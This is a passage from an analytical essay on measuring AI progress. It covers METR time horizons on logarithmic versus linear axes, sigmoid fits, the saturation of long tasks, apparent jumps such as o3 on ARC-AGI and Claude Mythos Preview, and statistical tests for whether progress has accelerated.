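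### Which axis fits ability?

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon in minutes, this update would have added more ability (426 minutes) than all earlier progress in AI combined (293 minutes).

On a logarithmic axis, the same update is 1.3 doublings. Getting from GPT-2, which could do tasks of about two seconds, to Opus 4.5 took 13 doublings. The update therefore accounts for 59% of the total rise on the linear axis and 9% on the logarithmic axis. Few people would say that this update mattered more than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, so the logarithmic axis seems closer to what we usually mean by ability.

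There is also a reason to expect this from how people work. Human completion times tend to follow a lognormal distribution, and differences in skill tend to multiply them. A task that is one step harder might take everyone twice as long, and a less skilled person might need three times as long for every task. The time would then grow exponentially with difficulty:

time = e^(difficulty - human ability)

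If each equal step of difficulty multiplied the time people need for a task, an AI that mastered those steps at a steady pace would have an exponentially growing time horizon, even though its ability was growing linearly. The length of a task would also depend on who METR hired to do it. On some tasks from METR's own code, its staff were about ten times as fast as the contractors.

The case for a linear axis is that employers pay for labour by the hour. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so a 293-minute task costs at least $244 and a 719-minute task at least $599. If we want to know how much paid work a single successful run can replace, a task twice as long is worth about twice as much, whether or not the model is twice as intelligent.

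But the horizon is less closely tied to economic value than it sounds. METR says doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. The horizon also leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

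The logarithmic axis does not give exactly equal intervals of difficulty either. METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, so difficulty plotted against the logarithm of human time is a straight line. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing this line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could be steep in some places and flat in others.

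The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, the new curve's predictions for tasks left out of the fit were better on average. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

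They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost perfectly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), and matched them more closely than they matched the horizons from their own improved model. METR's chart may therefore show ability better than it shows time. This could change for tasks longer than 30 hours, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of time.

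### What a logarithmic axis does to errors

On a logarithmic axis, an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, because log(kh) = log k + log h. We can therefore know the doubling time much better than any single horizon.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task length would make the slope wrong too. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, it would underestimate the length of those tasks.

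The same reasoning helps when we compare types of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A linear axis would make the computer-use curve almost invisible. On a logarithmic axis, the gap appears as 5 to 7 doublings, and two fields whose horizons double at the same rate form parallel lines.

A large gap in level can mean a fairly modest delay. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. That conversion works only if the lines are parallel. Naam argues that they are not, because OpenAI's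 internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

An exponential curve and a sigmoid (an S-curve that flattens at a ceiling) look almost the same at first. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest of them from November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^(-(δt + c)))

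Here t is the release date, γ is the ceiling, δ is the initial growth rate and c sets the timing. The inflection point, where a sigmoid changes from speeding up to slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that any such point was far in the future. The paper's mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The paper measured these errors in minutes, so the most recent models dominated the comparison. A 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while a 100% error on GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes adds only 16. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of axis.

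A logarithmic axis also shows the start of a slowdown earlier. The proportional growth rate of a sigmoid is

δ (1 - h/γ)

On a logarithmic axis, the slope of a logistic curve is already 10% below its initial value when the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and it has halved by the inflection point. On a linear axis, the curve is steepest at that point. If the horizon had passed its inflection point in June 2025, the line on a logarithmic chart should already have become much flatter. METR replied in its published FAQ that it had seen no sign of slowing. It added that when the data cover only the left side of a sigmoid, small changes in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

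Later models did not match the fitted curve. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so if the curve passed close to it, the ceiling was below about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the same month the paper came out. METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5 scored about 3 hours, but doubling that score still puts the ceiling at about 6 hours. The lower end of Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval was 5.3 hours, which is below that ceiling, so this one measurement was strong but not conclusive evidence against the curve.

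*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* also presented a second model that multiplied one sigmoid for base language models by another for reasoning. Its two inflections fell in November 2024 and June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026. The paper aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and accepted that exponential growth might continue. The evidence since then favours continued growth. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This doesn't rule out the two-part model, which is compatible with new breakthroughs.

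The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* objects more broadly that, although all exponential growth must end eventually, this is no reason to expect it to end just when someone analyses the data. It cites forecasters who repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off.

For a trend that we don't understand, it suggests Lindy's law, under which the typical trend lasts about as long again as it has lasted so far. With a Pareto distribution, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next b years is

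1 - a / (a + b)

If AI's current trend began in 2019, it is seven years old, and under the law the chance that it ends within two years is 1 - 7/9, or 22%. The essay questions what the Pareto assumption means for AI. The law is a reasonable guard against assuming that growth will stop now, but weak evidence about when it will. Knowledge of what limits growth, such as the supply of chips or electricity, should count for more.

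### When models outgrow the hardest tasks

When models saturate METR's tasks, the horizon becomes very uncertain, whereas an ordinary score would level off. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, few that it can't do are left.

Suppose a model solves 90% of 16-hour tasks and the slope is 0.7. The formula puts its horizon at about 140 hours, far beyond the longest task in the set. If it solves 95% instead, the horizon is about 295 hours. A difference of 5 percentage points, which could come from a single task, doubles the horizon.

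METR's published intervals show how quickly this became a problem:

| Model | Number of tasks in the set | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Between these two measurements, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for existing models, but within weeks there were again too few long tasks to measure a new model, Opus 4.6, precisely. The upper end of its interval is 12 times the lower end. Even on a logarithmic axis the interval is lopsided, reaching 2.5 doublings above the estimate and 1.2 below it. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours for this model to 8 or 20 hours.

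There is evidence of real progress despite the uncertainty. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

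Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. At $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000. METR's tasks typically get four attempts, which would cost $32,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part. METR already lacks valid human times for 29% of its tasks and uses expert estimates instead.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

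METR's November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original chart would not show these weaknesses, because its tasks all had answers that a program could check.

### Matching the axis to the question

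| Question | Axis |
|---|---|
| Is the horizon growing at a constant percentage rate? | Logarithmic horizon |
| How much paid work can one successful run replace? | Linear horizon, in hours |
| Is ability on a test rising steadily? | Log-odds of the score |
| How fast is a rare success becoming more common? | Logarithmic success rate |
| How fast are failures disappearing near 100%? | Logarithmic error rate |
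| How many failures will people have to fix? | Linear error rate |
| How many months is one developer behind another? | Either, since the dates stay the same |

A few habits prevent most misreadings:

- Give the size of a leap in both units. "426 minutes, or 1.3 doublings" lets readers see how much the axis matters.
- Fit the trend on the scale that the claim is about. To test for exponential growth, fit a line to the logarithms, so that the latest models don't decide the result alone.
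- Before calling a recent rise an explosion, end the linear chart a few years earlier. If the rise looks just as sudden there, the axis is probably creating the effect.
- Mark the range that the tasks cover. For METR's 2026 chart, shade everything above 16 hours and show the full confidence intervals there. A trend line through that area is an extrapolation, even where it passes through plotted points.

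## Check whether a jump is only a gap between measurements

Whichever axis we choose, a progress curve has points only where someone tested a model. If ability rises steadily through a long gap between tests, the next point can be far above the last one and look like a sudden jump.

Take a series of models that gains 3 log-odds units a year. If we test the best model six months before the trend reaches 50% and again six months after, the score leaps from 18% to 82%. Testing every quarter shows a climb:

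| Months from the midpoint | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| -6 | -1.5 | 18.2% |
| -3 | -0.75 | 32.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| +3 | +0.75 | 67.9% |
| +6 | +1.5 | 81.8% |

No quarter adds more than 18 points. The choice of dates also matters, even if the tests are a year apart. Extending the first schedule by a year in each direction gives scores of 1%, 18%, 82% and 99%, with a 64-point leap in the middle. Moving every test by six months gives 5%, 50% and 95%, with two 45-point rises. In log-odds, every yearly gain on both schedules is 3 units. So before calling a gain a jump, we should convert the scores to log-odds and divide the gain by the time it took.

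### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps are real pauses between record-setting models. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A chart of record scores stays flat for that year and then steps up, even if developers' unreleased models were improving throughout.

Companies also hold finished models back for different lengths of time. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, then finishes the next one in July of the following year and releases it immediately. The models were finished 18 months apart but released 12 months apart, so a chart that plots release dates makes progress look 50% faster than it was.

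Late testing has a similar effect. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide to finding sudden advances in the history of technology, dates an advance to 2015 if it happened at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015. This avoids claiming progress too early, but it can make five years of improvement look as if it happened all at once.

A score can jump without a new model if the test settings change. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, GPT-4o scored 5% with an ordinary prompt. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write 2,048 programs per puzzle, checked them against the puzzle's examples, and reached 43%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concludes that a system with a variable computing budget has no single objective score, because its score depends on the budget.

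### How release timing changes the apparent pace

As section 1 noted, counting new records makes the apparent pace of progress depend on how a company divides up its releases. A company that normally sets four records a year would set only one if it held a year's improvements for a single release, and twelve if it released an upgrade every month. Progress would seem to slow in the first case and speed up in the second, even though the model at the end of the year would be the same.

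Measuring ability instead of counting records removes most of this problem, but a trend line can still depend on how often companies release models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore prepares the dates in four ways:

| Method | Data points | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Record at release | Every model that beats all earlier ones | Small or cheap models don't pull the curve down |
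| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants don't crowd the chart |
| Daily maximum | The best result so far, repeated for every day | Busy months don't get extra weight |
| Daily interpolation | Every day on a straight line from one record to the next | More frequent releases don't look like faster progress |

The daily maximum still has a bias that interpolation removes. Suppose ability rises by 1 unit a month, and models come out yearly for two years and then every two months. Just before each yearly release, the best public model is almost 12 months out of date. With releases every two months, it is never more than two months out of date, so the public record catches up with the trend.

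| Year | Average daily maximum | Average of interpolated values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 29 | 30 |

The yearly gain in the daily maximum grows from 12 units to 17, an apparent acceleration of about 40%. The interpolated values rise by 12 units each year. But interpolation would also turn a real breakthrough in the last month of a gap into a smooth year-long climb, so it is poorly suited to finding jumps, though it is a good way to estimate the average pace. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions about acceleration (discussed in section 9) with all four methods.

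### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it came. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the stretch of data that best shows the earlier trend, and decide whether the trend is linear or exponential.
2. Divide the progress over that stretch by its length to get the earlier rate, r.
3. Divide the new gain by r to get the years of progress it represents.
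4. Subtract the years that passed since the last measurement.

If the measure goes from y₀ at time t₀ to y₁ at time t₁, the size of the jump is

(y₁ - y₀) / r - (t₁ - t₀)

For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

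The last step corrects for gaps between records. If nobody sets a record for a century and the next one exactly matches the progress expected over that time, the size of the jump is zero. AI Impacts usually keeps the old rate after one large jump, and it recognises a new, faster trend only after a second large jump in a row.

For an exponential trend, y is the logarithm of the measure. The choice of scale can change the result a lot. Suppose one model scored 10% two years ago, another scored 20% a year ago, and a new one scores 60%.

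| Scale of the trend | Earlier rate per year | New gain | Years of progress | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 10 points | 40 points | 4.0 | 3.0 years |
| Logarithm of the score | 1 doubling | 1.6 doublings | 1.6 | 0.6 years |
| Log-odds | 0.81 units | 1.79 units | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.17 halvings | 1 halving | 5.9 | 4.9 years |

The same three scores give a jump of anywhere from seven months to almost five years. If we have no reason to prefer one scale, we should report the whole range.

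Estimates of historical jumps vary just as much. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that the *Great Eastern*, a huge nineteenth-century steamship, came about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If the trend was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself was rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size. The investigation also found that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and is often called a breakthrough, did not have an error rate ten years ahead of the trend on a linear, logarithmic or inverse scale. This test is weak because the trend covered only two years and a ten-year threshold could miss a jump of several years. Months are a more useful unit for today's AI.

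A large jump isn't enough to show a break from the earlier trend if that trend was unclear. AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 38 historical trends, but judged only 20 of them to be clear departures from an established trend. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these counts can't show how common jumps are in general.

### OpenAI's o3 and ARC-AGI

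In each ARC-AGI puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes this as a "step-function increase", because language models had taken four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, the rise from 5% to 75.7% would have taken about 57 years.

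That comparison leaves out several results from the preceding months. We can also convert the scores with the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for this test in section 6:

implied ECI = 145.4 + logit(score) / 0.21

| System | Date | Score | Implied ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | 131.4 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | 138.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 32% | 141.8 |
| Jeremy Berman's system, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 December 2024 | 53.6% | 146.1 |
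| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 20 December 2024 | 75.7% | 150.8 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 20 December 2024 | 87.5% | 154.7 |
| Released o3, medium setting | April 2025 | 53% | 146.0 |

The score for o1 is the highest that Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives for that model. Berman's result, described in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, came only two weeks before o3's, from a system that searched for solutions with a model that scored 14% by itself. Programs without language models had also done well. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a brute-force search could have reached 49% as early as 2020. A chart of the best systems of any kind would therefore never have shown a leap from 5%.

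The size of the jump depends on the starting point and the earlier rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates progress at 6 ECI points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning, and 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024.

| Starting point | Gain to o3 preview at 75.7% | Months of progress at 6 points a year | Months at 14 points a year | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
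| GPT-4o | 19.4 points | 39 | 17 | 7 |
| o1-preview | 12.6 points | 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Berman's system | 4.7 points | 9 | 4 | 0.5 |

Under AI Impacts' rules, the slower rate is the right one, because nobody could have established the faster trend by December 2024. At the slower rate, o3 was about 32 months early measured from GPT-4o, and about nine months early measured from Berman's system. Even 32 months is far less than 57 years, though it is still a large jump. These figures are imprecise because they come from one test of 100 puzzles. The standard error of GPT-4o's score alone is equivalent to about 2 ECI points.

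Computing power explains part of the gain. GPT-4o and o1-preview had one attempt at each puzzle, while the o3 preview used at least six samples. Greenblatt's search had raised GPT-4o's score by the equivalent of 12.7 ECI points, as much as the increase from o1-preview to the o3 preview. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 took about 172 times as much computing and added 3.9 points, or about three months of progress at the faster rate. It also raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with about $5 for people.

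OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing available and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On the full index, the released o3 scored 147.1 and o1 scored 142.7. That gain of 4.4 points in four months is close to what a rate of 14 points a year predicts, although the estimate of that rate includes these two models.

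The released o3 still made real progress on this test, scoring well above the level of around 30% where most models that reason in a single chain of steps had stalled. High scores like the preview's also became affordable fairly quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, about a year after the preview, reached 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle. But a chart that connects GPT-4o directly to the o3 preview makes the advance look far more abrupt than it was.

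### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, the report on a model's tests and risks, introduced an in-house version of the ECI that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its own record-setting models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the break at each of the three preceding models, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

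The claim that Anthropic made eight months of progress in two comes from the highest figure, 4.3, since 4.3 × 2 = 8.6. But with the break at Opus 4.6, the second "trend" connects only two models, so its slope is the gap between them divided by two months. If Anthropic had released the second model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.9.

Other estimates are lower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates about six months of progress in two months, or in three if we count until a full release, since only selected partners had access at first. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend rising 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Subtracting the time that passed leaves a jump of 6.6 months for the first claim and 4 or 3 months for Todd's.

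All of these figures come from Anthropic's index, and Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. The error bars show how much its score changes when a random fifth of the benchmarks is left out, so they can't reveal a bias that most of the internal tests share. Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This check is useful because the method can easily produce false alarms. In *Rosetta Stone*'s simulations, a similar test found an acceleration 38% of the time when there was none.

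Outside analysts converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's public scale and estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161, which was on trend. Because the estimate relies on Anthropic's scores, it isn't independent evidence against a jump, but it does show that the comparison group matters. The public trend includes models from OpenAI and Google, and Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on that index. A company that is catching up can make a large jump relative to its own past without moving the overall frontier ahead of trend. Todd also suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, where Mythos Preview was especially strong.

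Another possible explanation is the model's size. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times as large. An unusually big increase in training compute can bring forward progress that would otherwise have come later, but a company can't keep making increases that big. In that case the jump is real, but later models should fall back towards the old trend.

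Opus 4.7 came out within days of the Mythos announcement and scored only 1 point above the earlier trend, within the margin of error. But it came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also doesn't affect Anthropic's slope ratio, because it scored below an earlier model and so set no record. Under Epoch AI's "named releases" method, it would count and make the later slope less steep.

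Later scores show that the fastest estimated pace, eight months' progress in two, did not last on this index. At that pace, 4.3 times the usual 14 points a year, the best public score would have risen by about 25 points from April to September 2026. Claude Fable 5, the leader in September, was less than 2 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview, and even the top of its 90% interval was less than 5 points above that estimate. A smaller acceleration remains possible.

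The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. After combining about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. One of Anthropic's tests involved exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded often. Nearly all of its successes used the same two bugs, so its 250 attempts were much less informative than attempts at 250 separate problems would have been. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

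## Test whether an acceleration is real

A jump raises a curve once, while an acceleration keeps widening the gap between the curve and its old trend. Telling the two apart takes several models released after the supposed change, and a scale chosen before anyone looks at the result. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the scale. Log-odds on one test, ECI points and the logarithm of the time horizon are all reasonable choices, but trying several and keeping the most dramatic is not.
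2. Write down what a constant rate predicts: y = a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the yearly gain.
3. Fit rival curves, including one that allows both a jump and a change of pace.
4. Fit each curve to the early data and check its predictions against later data. A curve with more parameters nearly always fits old data better, so a good fit to them proves little.
5. Repeat the test on other scales and with other sets of benchmarks.

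For step 3, a simple choice is

y = a + bt + J × [t ≥ τ] + d × max(0, t - τ)

where τ is the date of the change, J is the size of the jump, and [t ≥ τ] is 1 from that date on and 0 before it. The pace goes from b to b + d, so the acceleration is (b + d)/b.

Leaving the jump size J out of the fit can create a false acceleration. If a jump falls in the middle of a period of T years, a straight line fitted to that period is too steep by about 1.5 J/T. A jump of 6 ECI points halfway through a year adds 9 points a year to the fitted slope. If the true pace is a constant 15 points a year, the fitted line rises by 24 points a year, and progress appears to have accelerated 1.6-fold.

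### False alarms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test a method for detecting accelerations. The researchers simulated models whose ability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks rose steadily. They estimated the models' abilities from the simulated scores alone, then fitted a line with one break to the abilities of the best models, choosing the break that gave the closest fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

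With moderate noise, a doubled pace was detectable within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

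The same search also found accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Because the search can put the break anywhere, it tends to pick a date when a run of lucky scores follows a run of unlucky ones. The researchers call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to examine more closely.

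A false-alarm rate of 38% makes a detection weak evidence. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the search never misses a real acceleration. After a detection, the chance rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 40%

Waiting helps more than we might expect. Suppose a new record model comes out every six or seven weeks, and each index value has an independent error of about 2 points, roughly what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 in section 6 implies. The standard error of the new slope is then:

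| Time since the change | Record models | Standard error of the slope, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 23 |
| 6 months | 4 | 7 |
| 1 year | 8 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 16 | 0.9 |

An increase from 8 to 15 points a year would be about one standard error after six months and almost three after a year. Detecting it within three months would require much less noise or many more models.

### The acceleration of 2024

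*Rosetta Stone* ran its search on real data and found a break in April 2024. The best models went from improving by 0.352 units a year to 0.689, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of the paper's twofold threshold. On the ECI's scale, the two slopes are about 8 and 16 points a year. Epoch AI later found a 90% acceleration in the ECI, also dated to April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024.

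The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. The next table uses Epoch AI's index values from late 2025 and connects the end points of each period, which is cruder than fitting a line. The "before" period ends with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and the "after" period runs from there to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

| Start of the earlier trend | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Ratio |
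|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 7.9 | 16.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.2 | 16.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 12 |

Progress measured from the later starting points looks slow because GPT-4 held the lead for so long. The early values are also imprecise. The interval for GLaM, a Google model, runs from 89 to 116. If its true value is 89, progress was as fast before April 2024 as afterwards, but if it is 116, the pace more than tripled after that date.

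The date of the break is also uncertain. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break. When scores jump, a fitted line that can bend but not jump may bend before the jump occurs, so the April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Models without reasoning were also improving. In Epoch AI's later data, the best score among them rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, about 9.5 points a year.

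In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more careful test that compared eight curves on four measures. One was a straight line, and another was a line with at most one bend. A third used separate lines for models with and without reasoning, so it allowed both a jump and a change of pace. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

For each measure, the analysts fitted the curves to the earliest data and predicted all later results. Then they added one observation and did it again. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. They also checked whether removing single observations, or blocks of days, changed which curve ranked first.

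| Measure | First forecasts made from data up to | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Faster progress |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | January 2024 | Faster progress |
| Combined maths index | September 2024 | Faster progress |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | Constant progress |

On the three measures that sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up, which matters a great deal for forecasts.

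WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train for success. Progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

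### Could the tests have caused the break?

Benchmarks changed at about the same time as models did. From 2024 on, researchers introduced many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. The ECI corrects for this, but only if every test follows the assumed S-curve (section 6).

A small departure from that curve can be enough. Suppose ability rises by exactly 1 unit a year on a new four-option test, and nobody corrects the scores for guessing.

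| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score with guessing | Log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -2 | 33.9% | -0.67 | |
| 1 | -1 | 45.2% | -0.19 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 3 | +1 | 79.8% | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| 4 | +2 | 91.1% | 2.32 | 0.95 |

The yearly gain doubles even though the pace is constant. If an index uses the first two models to link this test to an older one, it will underestimate the new test's slope and overstate every later gain. Other departures produce a false slowdown. For example, all-or-nothing scoring makes log-odds rise fastest at the low end (section 4).

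METR's time horizon may also switch from a flatter to a steeper test. Its shortest tasks are single steps of software work, while most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. Small improvements per step add up over a long task, so success on long tasks should rise more steeply with ability. Models' progress through the task set speeds up after they pass about a quarter of the tasks, close to where the single-step tasks end. If the ECI and the time horizon both switched to steeper tests in 2024, their agreement is much weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between two independent measurements. WeirdML would then show no acceleration because it is a single test with a fairly flat slope throughout.

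I find two facts hard to square with the idea that the tests explain everything.

The time horizon kept growing quickly after 2024. According to Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis (section 7), tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so the horizon should have risen quickly through that range and then slowed. Instead, its doubling time fell from about six months between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes, to about four months between o1 and GPT-5.

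Developers also sped up at different levels of ability. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which sped up only in late 2025. OpenAI's best model scored about 128 on the ECI in May 2024, and Anthropic's scored about 146 in September 2025. If the break came from a seam at one point on the scale, every developer's line should bend at that point. But a mix of tests that favours reasoning could still produce breaks at different levels, because developers adopted reasoning at different times.

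Better data could separate the explanations:

- Give the same fixed set of questions to models from before and after the break. If the pace really changed, the change should appear on questions that already existed in 2023, as long as models have not saturated them.
- Fit METR's short and long tasks separately. A real acceleration should appear in both groups, while a seam should disappear.
- Use answers to individual questions and let each test have its own curve, instead of assuming one shape for all.

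### METR's assessment of Anthropic

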